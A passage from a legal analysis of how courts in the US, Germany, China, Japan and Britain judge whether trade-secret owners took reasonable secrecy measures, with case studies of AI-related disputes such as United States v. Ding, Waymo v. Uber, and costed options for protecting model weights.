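Trinidad both owned the claimed secrets and typed them in. The case is less clear when an engineer pastes a company's code into a personal account against the company's rules. The company has not consented, and the Eighth Circuit held in AvidAir that an owner's efforts can be reasonable even when it trusts someone who breaks a promise. But if managers know that staff do this every day and neither stop it nor provide a safer tool, the company starts to resemble Yellowfin. A rule that everyone ignores would be poor evidence of reasonable measures, and IPWatchdog advises against banning AI tools outright because employees who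 find them useful are likely to evade the ban.

Collings (2026), in *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, describes a growing body of law on secrets entered into public AI tools. As the title suggests, companies cannot yet rely on that law for the details.

### A loss with a different cause

Commentators have sometimes blamed weak secrecy for defeats that had another cause. On January 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled against NEXT Payment Solutions, which had built appointment-scheduling software for CLEAResult, a company that runs energy-efficiency programs for utilities. The dispute was about software, and the court did not find fault with NEXT's secrecy measures. ALTO Litigation's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* incorrectly describes the dispute as one over customer lists and pricing, and concludes that owners need disciplined proof of their secrecy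 measures.

In *NEXT Payment Solutions, Inc. v. CLEAResult Consulting, Inc.* (2026), NEXT lost because it never identified its secrets. It listed thirty-four software modules and five combinations but described only what they did, such as sending customers automatic notifications, and not how they did it. Judge Maldonado explained that anyone using the software could see those functions. The source code and algorithms might have qualified as trade secrets, but NEXT produced no evidence of them and conceded that CLEAResult never had access to the code.

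CLEAResult's staff had signed NDAs. Maldonado wrote that these might be relevant to whether the staff could lawfully use what they saw, but did not make the functions a trade secret. This is in tension with Turret Labs, in which the Second Circuit treated confidentiality agreements with users as the natural way to protect functions that every user can see. The two decisions can be reconciled, because an agreement can keep a few customers from revealing a feature that the trade does not know, but it cannot make a secret of a feature as common as online appointment booking.

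### Missing promises or weak security?

In each of the ten cases below, somebody had received the information without a clear duty to protect it.

| Case | How the owner lost | Who had no clear duty |
|---|---|---|
| Electro-Craft (1983) | Reversal after trial | Customers, suppliers and visitors |
| Tax Track (2007) | Summary judgment | Many recipients of the plan |
| Fail-Safe (2012) | Summary judgment | The defendant |
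| nClosures (2014) | Summary judgment | Others with access to the designs |
| Yellowfin (2018) | Summary judgment | The departing sales executive |
| Abrasic 90 (2019) | Preliminary injunction refused | Employees, including the former president |
| Farmers Edge (2020) | Summary judgment | A third party |
| Turret Labs (2022) | Complaint dismissed | Lufthansa and its users |
| Trinidad (2026) | Complaint dismissed | OpenAI |
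| A+PEL (2026) | Summary judgment | Course participants |

These ten well-known defeats are not a random sample, and several of the owners also had poor security. Cases in which an owner had one kind of protection without the other are more informative. Turret Labs had caged servers and Yellowfin had passwords, but both lost because they lacked a promise of confidentiality. K-2 won despite loose security, PlayWood won on an oral promise, and the Fourth Circuit revived Sherbrooke's complaint based on confidentiality clauses alone. A missing promise is therefore the more common cause of defeat, at least in cases against employees and business partners.

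nClosures is the main exception, because the defendant itself had promised. There the owner had neither asked others for promises nor restricted access, and the court considered those failures together. Courts also tend to forgive a single gap in a working system, as the Eighth Circuit did for Surgidev. Yellowfin had no comparable set of measures to fall back on once it let Barker take the information home.

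None of these owners lost to a stranger who had broken into a well-guarded computer, where security would matter more. The closest of the ten cases is Turret Labs, which involved a suggestion of hacking. The judges asked which of the company's measures might have kept the intruder out.

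## How do courts outside the United States apply the test?

Courts in most trading countries start from the wording of the TRIPS Agreement, a 1994 intellectual property treaty that obliges members of the World Trade Organization to protect trade secrets. Article 39.2(c) requires the person lawfully in control of the information to have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. Article 2(1)(c) of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU's trade-secrets law, uses the same words. National Law Review's *Protections Afforded by EU Trade Secrets Directive* traces the EU definition to TRIPS and notes its similarity to the UTSA.

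National courts decide which measures are reasonable, so a contract clause that meets the requirement in one country may not meet it in another. The EU's Court of Justice could impose one reading on all member states, but it had not yet clarified the key provisions of the Trade Secrets Directive when the EU Intellectual Property Office published *Trade Secrets Litigation Trends in the EU* (2023). For that study, researchers at the University of Turin analyzed about 700 judgments from 2017 to 2022 and found that courts adjusted the requirement to the value of the secret and to the owner's size and industry. They also found that a confidentiality agreement needs to identify clearly what it protects.

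Failure to take reasonable steps was the second most common defense in those judgments, after the argument that the information was generally known, according to Clifford Chance's *Trade secrets litigation trends in the EU* (2023). The law firm cautions that the study covered only cases decided at trial on the merits. In its experience, trade-secret claims are much more likely to settle before trial than patent and other intellectual-property claims.

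### Germany: from a wish to a duty

The requirement was new to German owners. Under the old unfair-competition statute, the owner's wish to keep the information secret was enough (Hoeren and Münker 2021). The Trade Secrets Act, which took effect on April 26, 2019, requires appropriate secrecy measures, and the claimant must prove them, according to Grünecker's *Trade Secret Protection in Germany*. The act also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy, which is not part of the Directive's definition.

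The legislature provided no transition period. A company that had wanted secrecy but taken no measures to protect it could therefore lose the right to an injunction when the act took effect, even against someone who had already stolen its files. The appeals court in Hamm examined the measures such a company had taken before the act existed. The appeals court in Stuttgart refused to require that the owner had met the new standard at the time of the theft. Oldekop and Hoppe (2021), in *Von Stopfaggregaten und Schaumstoffsystemen*, agree with the Stuttgart court on this point, because before the act an owner was entitled to an injunction without having taken any measures.

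The Stuttgart ruling, given on November 19, 2020 in case 2 U 575/19, concerned foam systems. It is better known for its attempt to say what measures are appropriate. WilmerHale's *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret* (2021) lists the factors, which the judges took from the government's draft of the act:

- the nature and value of the secret;
- its importance to the business;
- the cost of developing it;
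- the size of the business;
- its usual security measures;
- how it labels information;
- its contracts with employees and business partners.

American judges would dispute little in that list, but the Stuttgart court also set a minimum, which American courts have avoided doing. An owner may entrust the information only to people who need it for their work and are bound to secrecy. The judges were especially critical of letting staff keep secret files on private devices without a password, because the owner then cannot stop a family member from opening the files or a later buyer of the device from recovering them. Yellowfin, the Florida boat builder, made much the same mistake. The Stuttgart court also expected a business to lock up secret papers or the room where they are kept.

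Oldekop and Hoppe conclude that neither Stuttgart nor Hamm applied a particularly lenient standard. Both courts gave considerable weight to security gaps that the company knew about but had not closed, and it also mattered whether employees consistently followed the company's rules. But Grünecker reports that the Düsseldorf appeals court held in March 2021 that an owner does not need "optimal protection" or "extreme security".

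### The clause that covered everything

Many employers try to satisfy the requirement with one clause in the employment contract that makes everything confidential forever. Germany's highest labor court considered such a clause on October 17, 2024, in *Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, case 8 AZR 172/23 (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2024).

The employer made filling machines for food and drink, along with about 34 billion packaging sleeves a year. In 2015 one of its technology managers used a pseudonym to email machine performance data and the sleeves' exact dimensions to the owners of a potential competitor. He left at the end of 2016 to work for one of the employer's main customers. The employer found out about the emails in October 2018 and sought an injunction against further disclosure.

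The court was willing to assume that the emails had broken the old law, but the employer still lost because an injunction under the new act requires that the information be a trade secret at the time of judgment. The employer said it shared the data only with staff who needed it, told them of its value, controlled access to its site and had adequate computer security. The regional labor court in Cologne had found these measures insufficient given the value the employer claimed for the data. The contracts contained no confidentiality clauses about specific information, the employer had no system of checks, and its statements about computer security were too general to assess.

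The federal judges could review that finding only for legal error, and the employer had not challenged it, so the ruling is weak authority on how much security a German company needs. It is much stronger authority on the contract, which the judges considered separately.

The manager had promised not to disclose business secrets or any other company matters he learned of, during his employment or afterward. The judges held that this promise was void for the period after he left. They relied on the German civil code's rules against unfair standard terms and said the Trade Secrets Act itself did not invalidate the clause. A former employee may normally compete and use what he has learned, unless the employer agrees a non-compete clause with him and pays compensation for it. The blanket promise would have had a similar effect to a non-compete clause, with no time limit and no payment. The court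 wrote that a duty of silence after employment ends can cover at most individual, specifically identified trade secrets.

The rule encourages employers to give staff the kind of notice that Varadarajan thinks precautions should provide. But this manager hardly needed that notice, since he wrote to a potential competitor under a false name. Under German law, he still avoided the injunction because of what his employer had failed to do for its staff in general.

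Lower courts have also asked whether a blanket clause counts as a secrecy measure. Luther's *German Trade Secrets Act* describes a ruling on a customer list that a former employee had kept. The clause expressly covered information that was not secret, and the court thought the statutory requirement would lose its meaning if such a clause satisfied it. The employer had also known that the former employee still had the list and had not asked for it back. But the court found sufficient protection for his private work records, which his contract required him to return.

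A 2025 decision of the Baden-Württemberg regional labor court is stricter still. Koneberg (2026) reports that an employer asked the court to treat its design drawings and a calculation spreadsheet as confidential during a lawsuit. The employer kept the files on a local server in a locked cabinet, and only a limited group of named people could open them, each with a personal password. The court refused because the confidentiality clauses covered everything, which made them ineffective, and because secrets allegedly worth millions needed more protection. The judges mentioned access logs, watermarks, access rights granted case by case, and technical blocks on external drives and on sending files by email.

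This decision was about handling documents and did not finally resolve the claim, but it is still hard to reconcile with the principle that protection need not be optimal. Posner would have asked what a ban on emailing files would cost a company whose engineers work with the drawings every day. Koneberg mentions no such calculation.

### China: a list of measures

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires a trade secret's owner to have taken "corresponding" confidentiality measures. The Supreme People's Court explained the term in a judicial interpretation that took effect in September 2020 and that lower courts apply. Article 1 of the interpretation lists algorithms, data and computer programs among the technical information that can qualify as a trade secret, so an AI developer does not have to argue that these types of material are eligible.

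Article 5 requires the owner to have acted before the alleged theft. Judges consider the nature of the secret and of the medium that holds it, its commercial value, how recognizable the measures are, how well they match the secret, and the owner's intention to keep it confidential. Article 6 then gives examples:

- a confidentiality agreement or contract clause;
- confidentiality requirements that the owner communicates to staff, suppliers, customers or visitors through training, company rules or written notices;
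- limits on visitors to factories and workshops;
- marking, classifying, isolating or encrypting the secret, or limiting who can reach it;
- restrictions on access, storage and copying on computers and networks;
- requiring departing employees to return or delete material and to remain bound.

One measure from this list, or another reasonable one, can be enough if it would prevent a leak in normal circumstances. A signed agreement therefore helps a Chinese claimant, but a judge can still find it inadequate for the secret. In 2011, in a case brought by the Shanghai company Furi, the Supreme People's Court held that a non-compete clause did not count as a confidentiality measure because it did not express a wish to keep secrets or identify the information the company regarded as secret.

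Chinese procedure helps owners more than German procedure does. Since 2019, once an owner offers preliminary evidence of its secrecy measures and reasonably indicates that someone has infringed, the defendant must prove that the information is not a trade secret.

### Japan: could the employee tell?

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects useful information that is not publicly known and that the owner manages as a secret. The economy ministry's guidelines on the last condition do not bind courts but describe the minimum an owner needs for legal protection. Under the guidelines, the owner must take measures, reasonable in the circumstances, that let employees recognize its intention to keep the information secret.

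Judges used to discuss restricted access and recognizability as two elements of the test. Since 2015 the guidelines have treated restricted access mainly as one way to make secrecy recognizable, so weak access controls do not defeat a claim if staff could tell by other means that the information was secret. This comes close to Varadarajan's theory that precautions should give notice. Among other changes, the ministry's March 2025 revision of the guidelines advised that a secret does not automatically become public when a thief posts it on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

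Since 2019, Japan has also separately protected large collections of data that a business supplies to selected customers under electronic controls such as passwords. This protection could help a company that sells access to a training dataset too widely for the dataset to count as a trade secret.

### Britain: two tests side by side

Before the Directive, British owners sued for "breach of confidence", as the legal-news site Mondaq notes. Judges had developed this claim without a statute. Under Coco v. Clark, a 1968 dispute over a moped engine, the claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the defendant used it without permission. Precautions are evidence on the first two points but, as under the 1939 American Restatement, not a separate condition.

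Britain adopted the Directive's definition of a trade secret, including the reasonable-steps requirement, in 2018 regulations and kept it after leaving the EU. But the regulations left the older claim for breach of confidence in place, and they treat taking or using a trade secret as unlawful when it breaches confidence. An owner whose precautions fall short of the statutory definition can therefore still sue under the older claim.

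Under the older law, the Court of Appeal held in Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler (1986) that an employee's implied duty after leaving covers only trade secrets and information of similar confidentiality. The court considered, among other things, whether the employer had impressed on staff that the information was confidential, so an employer that never does so takes a risk in Britain too.

### The same laboratory in each country

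Suppose an AI laboratory has 400 employees, and each has signed a standard clause promising never to reveal anything learned at work. All of them, including the accountants, can open the folder containing the laboratory's training recipe with an ordinary company password. Nobody labels the files or checks who copies them. A researcher saves the recipe to a private drive, resigns and joins a competitor.

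In Germany the laboratory would probably lose its claim for an injunction. The accountants did not need the recipe, so the laboratory fails the Stuttgart minimum, and its clause is void once the researcher has left. Arguing that the copying happened during employment would not save the claim, since the packaging manager also sent his emails while still employed. The outcome is less certain in other EU countries, because the rule that voids the clause comes from German contract law. But the EUIPO study suggests that a clause that identifies nothing would help the laboratory little there.

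A Chinese court could rule for either side. The clause appears on the Article 6 list, and the laboratory's preliminary evidence might shift the burden to the researcher. He would reply that an agreement covering everything does not correspond to any particular secret, and that open access made a leak likely. The recipe's value would strengthen his reply, because value is an Article 5 factor.

In Japan, the researcher's understanding would matter more than the accountants' passwords. Someone who helped develop the recipe would struggle to claim that he did not recognize it as secret, especially if colleagues never discussed it outside the company. The laboratory would find it harder to show that he recognized a routine document from the same folder as secret, since the clause treats that document and the recipe alike.

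The laboratory would have its best chance in Britain. English courts have long held that an employee who copies the employer's confidential records for later use breaches a duty owed during employment, as in Robb v. Green (1895), where a manager copied a customer list. A judge could grant a remedy for that breach without deciding whether the laboratory's steps were reasonable. In the United States, the complaint would probably survive a motion to dismiss because of the clause, as Sherbrooke's did, but a jury could still find that leaving the folder open was unreasonable.

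A laboratory with staff in several of these countries would do well to draft its contracts to meet the German standard. A clause that names the recipe, the weights and the training data is no harder to write than one that covers everything, and denying accountants access to the folder would hardly slow the research.

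## How have AI companies' measures fared in court?

Lawyers for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, argued at his criminal trial in San Francisco in January 2026 that Google had given too many people access to its AI documents. They said more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents he had copied, but the jury still convicted him.

Courts have considered the owner's precautions in few lawsuits over AI, which makes United States v. Ding unusually useful. Trinidad was about a user's own disclosures to a chatbot, and X.AI v. Bonta is about a California law on disclosing training data. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) says OpenEvidence v. Pathway will probably depend on whether "improper" prompts to an AI system count as improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

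### Google's precautions

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its data centers run AI work on graphics chips. The documents he took described Google's own AI chips, the machines that held them, and the software and network cards that joined thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case concerned the equipment for training models, and none of the seven categories of trade secrets prosecutors listed covered model weights or training data.

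Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Google's measures were reasonable. They gave their account of those measures, and of how Ding got past them, in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025):

| Google's measure | What happened with Ding |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras at most entrances, and badge-controlled doors | A colleague scanned his badge on three days in December 2023 while he was in China. Google later saw this on its camera footage. |
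| Two-factor login, and identification of every device on the network | He was an authorized user with a Google laptop. |
| Monitoring of certain data transfers, and logs of uploads to outside storage | His method helped him avoid immediate detection, but his network history later revealed the uploads. |
| Alerts when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places | Prosecutors did not allege that his absence set one off. |
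| Access to sensitive files only for staff whose jobs related to them | His job gave him access. |
| An employment agreement and a code of conduct, both requiring secrecy | He signed both in 2019. |
| Security training for new staff, repeated periodically | Google required it of every employee. |

Google had almost every kind of measure that courts look for. Most could not stop Ding, because he was an employee whom Google had trusted with the files.

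### Nineteen months and a notes app

Starting on May 21, 2022, Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Software that watches for the movement of known confidential files might not recognize a new PDF made from pasted text. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. Without telling Google, he also became chief technology officer of one Chinese startup during this period and had founded another by the end of May 2023.

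In December 2023, Google caught him uploading more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads nineteen months after the first one.

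That delay is the weakest part of Google's record. Searching one employee's upload history takes little effort, and Google already knew on December 8 that Ding had sent confidential files to a personal account. Relying on his signature instead is hard to justify under Posner's comparison of costs and benefits. An immediate search would have come too late to stop the uploads, but it might have limited what followed. Ding also downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own laptop that month, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

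It is harder to fault Google for letting employees copy material into a notes app. Banning copy and paste would slow down every engineer, much as a ban on copying drawings would have slowed Rockwell's. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts would have prevented the same method of copying with less disruption, although a determined employee could still photograph the screen. A jury could fault Google for not using such a block and still find its measures reasonable as a whole, as the Eleventh Circuit did with Compulife's missing identity check.

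### Too many readers and confusing labels

The defense focused on how Google had treated the documents internally. In opening statements, Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich said that Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology. She said Google had also labeled material "Confidential" that did not deserve it, including an image of a cartoon, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. She argued that a single document had little value without the infrastructure Google had spent billions of dollars on.

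By closing arguments, the defense's challenge to secrecy was more specific. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports three criticisms: over 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google's system of confidentiality ratings made no sense. "No one seemed to know what the system was," said Grant Fondo, another of the defendant's lawyers.

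The claim about access conflicts with the indictment, in which prosecutors said Google limited all seven categories to staff whose duties related to them. Both sides could be partly right, since Fondo spoke of many documents, not all.

Every Google employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, so even if 160,000 people could open a document, any employee who passed it to a competitor would have breached that agreement. Many recipients of the disclosures that defeated Tax Track had made no such promise. The number of readers still matters, because with more readers, more people might break their promise, and opening a file to almost everyone suggests that it is not very sensitive.

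Whether such openness is reasonable depends on how much it benefits the company. Engineers who can read each other's designs may avoid repeating work and find faults sooner, and Posner would count the loss of those benefits against restricting access. But that argument applies only to people who might use the designs, and Google would have lost little by denying its advertising sales staff access to chip specifications.

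The defense faulted Google for labeling both too few documents confidential and too many. Posner refused to put Rockwell on this "razor's edge." His reasoning answers the objection about the cartoon well, because a company should not lose its real secrets by being overcautious about trivial files. It doesn't excuse leaving technical documents unlabeled, especially if other documents in the same system carried a notice and a reader might infer that those without one weren't confidential.

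Ding hardly needed a label to know that he could not take the documents. He hid his second career and had a colleague scan his badge, which he would have had no reason to do if he believed he was allowed to take them. But the federal definition of a trade secret requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and a thief's guilty knowledge does not make up for measures the owner neglected.

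### Fifteen proven, 97 not

On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each category of secrets accounted for one count of each crime. The jurors also had to mark which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen.

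Those marks favored the prosecution much less than the verdict did. In a February motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defense said the jury had found that the government "failed to prove 97 of the 112 trade secrets". That leaves fifteen, or about 13%.

Reports of the trial refer to 105 documents, not 112, and the difference of seven matches the number of categories. The verdict form may have listed each category as a separate item alongside the 105 documents, or some documents may have appeared under more than one category. Both explanations are guesses from the arithmetic. If the first is right, the fifteen proven items could include all seven categories and as few as eight individual documents.

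To convict on all seven theft counts, the jury must have accepted Google's measures as reasonable for at least one item in each category. The jury therefore rejected the defense's general complaint about Google's system, at least for those items.

Nobody can tell from the verdict why the other 97 fell short, because the jury gave no reasons. Jurors may have thought that a document was too widely available inside Google, that a patent already disclosed its contents, or that it had no independent value. They may also have disagreed about a document, or stopped once they had agreed on enough to convict. Three hours for 105 documents averages less than two minutes each. By March the defense had adopted more cautious wording, writing that the jury "did not find" the 97 proven, according to the summary in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026).

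Comparing the two groups' access settings would help. If all fifteen had been open only to a small team and most of the 97 to the whole company, that would suggest that access mattered to the jury. It would not prove it, because companies tend to restrict their most valuable and least public documents, and the jury could have chosen those for their value.

### The judge's rulings after the verdict

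In mid-June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* case page. On June 29, he denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed a decision on whether Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government. In the passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his startup when he uploaded the files.

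The June 29 ruling supports Google's measures only indirectly. A judge who denies a motion to acquit for lack of evidence accepts that a rational jury could have found every element of the crime, including reasonable measures. The judge does not have to agree with the jury or say much about an element the defense did not press in its motion.

On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, which said the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government." But the thefts had ended that spring. The acquittal therefore has no bearing on how well Google kept its secrets. Chhabria said that the evidence supported the theft verdict, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

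MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. If he raises the point about the 160,000 readers again, the appeals court could answer it with reasons, which a jury verdict cannot give.

### Waymo and its audited list of users

Uber did not try the argument that Ding's lawyers made. In 2017 it was defending a lawsuit by Waymo, which had begun as Google's self-driving car project. Anthony Levandowski, a leading Waymo engineer, had downloaded more than 14,000 files shortly before resigning in January 2016. Uber then bought his new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its own self-driving work. The dispute was mainly over designs for lidar, the laser sensors that let a car detect its surroundings, so here too the secrets concerned hardware.

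Waymo's precautions were stricter than those that Ding's lawyers described at Google. Its design files were in a password-protected store that encrypted all traffic and checked each user against a list, which Waymo regularly audited. Users also needed a specialized program to get in. Levandowski searched the company's internal website for the login and setup instructions, installed the program on his work laptop and downloaded 9.7 gigabytes. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, then wiped the machine.

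In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California addressed Waymo's secrecy measures in part of one sentence of his ruling on its request for a preliminary injunction. Waymo had made "a strong showing" that its efforts were reasonable, and the defendants had not disputed it. The order is good evidence of which measures a well-advised opponent will not contest, but Alsup did not have to consider how much less would have been enough. Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury considered that question either.

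Once the measures were conceded, the parties argued over what the files contained. Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup wrote that not all of them qualified. He dismissed one as "Optics 101" because it was a general principle any engineer in the field would know. But he thought a specific design choice could qualify if Waymo had reached it through months of trial and error, even where the general approach was familiar. AI developers could make the same argument for a training setting they found by repeated experiment.

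Judge Alsup ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from its lidar work and to use all its authority to get the files back. Waymo's security was strong, but he refused to stop Uber from using the claimed secrets themselves, partly because Waymo had described them carelessly and claimed too much.

Waymo also took about ten months to notice the downloads. It became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when employees left to join Levandowski, and a security engineer discovered the downloads around October. Uber argued that Waymo could not urgently need an injunction when it had known of the downloads for months before suing in February 2017. Alsup disagreed, because Waymo had reasonably waited for evidence that Uber was using the files. That evidence had arrived in December, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with drawings of a circuit board for Uber.

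In both cases, the company's records helped prove the theft far more than they helped prevent it. Investigators could reconstruct Levandowski's search terms and how long he had connected the storage device only because Waymo had recorded that activity and somebody eventually looked. Both trade-secret owners also belonged to Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world. A finding that their systems were reasonable does not mean that a startup with thirty employees must match them.

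### CreateAI and the visible sensors

CreateAI had a weaker claim to secrecy. As TuSimple, it developed self-driving trucks, but it closed that business in the United States and later turned to AI entertainment. Its former chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, founded Bot Auto to continue working on self-driving trucks. In October 2024, CreateAI accused Hou of taking secrets about sensors, decision-making and automatic safety systems. A Texas trial judge, Sofia Adrogué, ruled for Hou that December, according to Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company*.

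On September 15, 2026, Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld the refusal of a temporary injunction in a case where CreateAI claimed the arrangement of sensors on its trucks as a trade secret. As Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, CreateAI had publicly shown the sensors' types and positions in a presentation to investors. The judges also compared external sensors to the side mirrors on an ordinary truck, which are obviously not secret.

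This part of the claim would have failed even if the investors had signed confidentiality agreements, because anyone on the highway could see where the sensors were. CreateAI could have kept their positions secret only by keeping its trucks off the road. It could still have protected what an onlooker cannot see, such as how the software combined the sensors' readings. A developer that is raising money can likewise leave out of its slides whatever customers will not be able to observe.

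The other disputed secret, CreateAI's methods for labeling road data, was closer to what AI laboratories hold. Human workers used the methods CreateAI had developed to mark objects and hazards in images from thousands of miles of driving. Its trucks relied on several convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used to analyze images, and training them required a great deal of this labeling. Bot Auto used a single transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots, which needed far less manual labeling.

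CreateAI pointed out that both companies sorted things into "red" and "green" classes. The court found that two shared high-level categories did not show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed system, and that the system would have been of little use to Bot Auto. In its *Brief of Appellee* (2025), Bot Auto had argued more broadly that the claimed secrets were publicly available and poorly protected. The court did not need to accept that argument to rule against CreateAI on the labeling methods, because its finding concerned use rather than secrecy.

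Brown warns against reading the decision as a rule that obsolete technology loses protection. The appeals judges were asking only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion on an early and incomplete record, and they also saw no irreparable injury. Still, obsolescence affects how much security is reasonable. If the industry stops using the kind of model a labeling method was designed for, a leak of that method costs the owner less. Under Posner's comparison, the owner can then justify spending less to prevent a leak, but must notice when the method becomes useful again.

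### xAI sued the new employer

Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the lawsuit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). The facts xAI alleged might point to theft by its former employees, but not by OpenAI.

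xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she did not let xAI try again. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) confirms that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot bring the same claim again in a new lawsuit.

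Lin did not need to examine xAI's security once she found that xAI had not adequately alleged misappropriation by OpenAI. Stronger security would not have changed the result, because the missing facts concerned events at OpenAI.

In Waymo, Alsup found that Uber knew, or at least should have known, that Levandowski had the files, and Uber could not produce any document showing that it had kept him away from its sensor designs. In Comet, the rival's chief executive had received the recording of an engineer's offer. xAI could not point to similar facts.

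An owner that discovers a departing employee's downloads can address this gap inexpensively by promptly writing to the new employer, naming the employee and describing the files. The new employer would then struggle to claim ignorance, though the letter would not prove that the company used any of the files. The letter would also have to be specific, because if it warned generally about everything the employee ever worked on, the new employer could comply only by refusing to hire them.

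### Can an employer set its staff up?

OpenAI has taken a more aggressive position in its dispute with Apple, alleging in a November 2026 counterclaim that Apple's own policies and products set departing employees up for accusations.

If an employer's systems automatically copy work files to employees' personal devices or accounts, employees may leave with confidential files without meaning to. That would weaken the inference that they stole the files, or that their new employer knew of a theft. This argument would have force even if Apple's secrecy measures were entirely reasonable, so it is not necessarily an attack on them, though it resembles one.

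OpenAI could use the same facts to attack Apple's measures if they showed that Apple let its secrets leave its control. Yellowfin lost after its customer files ended up on a sales executive's own devices, but it had neither a signed agreement with him nor an exit check. If Apple had both, the comparison would be weak. OpenAI could dispute Apple's measures in its defense without filing a counterclaim.

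## What is reasonable for weights, training data and recipes?

No court has yet decided whether a developer took reasonable measures to protect a model's weights, training data or training recipe. The secrets in United States v. Ding concerned equipment for training models, and those in Waymo v. Uber mainly concerned laser sensors. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about drawings, customer lists and motors.

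Those cases do not support a single standard for all three assets, because different people need access to each. Few employees need a personal copy of the weights. Engineers, outside suppliers and labeling workers all handle training data. Researchers need to know much of the recipe to do their jobs, and they still know it after they leave. A restriction that disrupts little work when applied to weights could therefore stop research if the developer applied it to the recipe.

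### Few people need a copy of the weights

Weights are large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about 200 times as much data as Anthony Levandowski downloaded from Waymo. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but would still have to move hundreds of gigabytes. The text a model produces for its users is tiny by comparison, so a developer can cap the data leaving the machines that hold the weights without disrupting much ordinary work.

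Researchers use the weights constantly, but most of them can run experiments remotely on the machine that stores the weights, without having their own copy. Rockwell's vendors needed the drawing in front of them to make a part. Limiting copies therefore disrupts an AI developer's work much less than it would have disrupted Rockwell's.

Posner's cost-benefit test requires a restriction only if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would lose $1 billion if a rival stole its weights, and that the risk of theft is 2% a year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Cutting the number of copies would halve the risk for $3 million a year. That would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so the test requires it. Then isolating the weights completely from other networks would lower the risk to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by another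 $5 million a year. The test doesn't require this step, because slower research would cost the developer $60 million a year.

| Step | Yearly theft risk | Further loss prevented per year | Further cost per year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | 2% to 1% | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Full isolation | 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | $60 million | No |

The developer must cut the number of copies, because doing so would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million in expected losses. It does not have to isolate the weights, because that would cost twelve times as much as the further loss it would prevent.

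A court should compare isolation with keeping fewer copies, rather than with doing nothing. Isolation would save $15 million by cutting the risk from 2% to 0.5%, but the developer can get $10 million of that saving by spending $3 million to keep fewer copies. Isolation would then add only $5 million in savings, so it would not be worthwhile even if it cost only $12 million.

Nobody knows the risk of theft to within a percentage point, so it matters how much the answer depends on the estimate. Cutting the number of copies pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, so a developer that refused to do it would have to persuade a jury that it was nearly useless. Isolation would have to lower the risk by six points to justify its cost, but only one point of risk remains.

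Weights also lose value as better models appear. The $3 million measure is no longer worth its cost once a theft would cost the developer less than $300 million. But deleting spare copies of an old model costs almost nothing, so a developer would struggle to justify keeping copies that nobody uses.

### Cloud hosts and deployment partners

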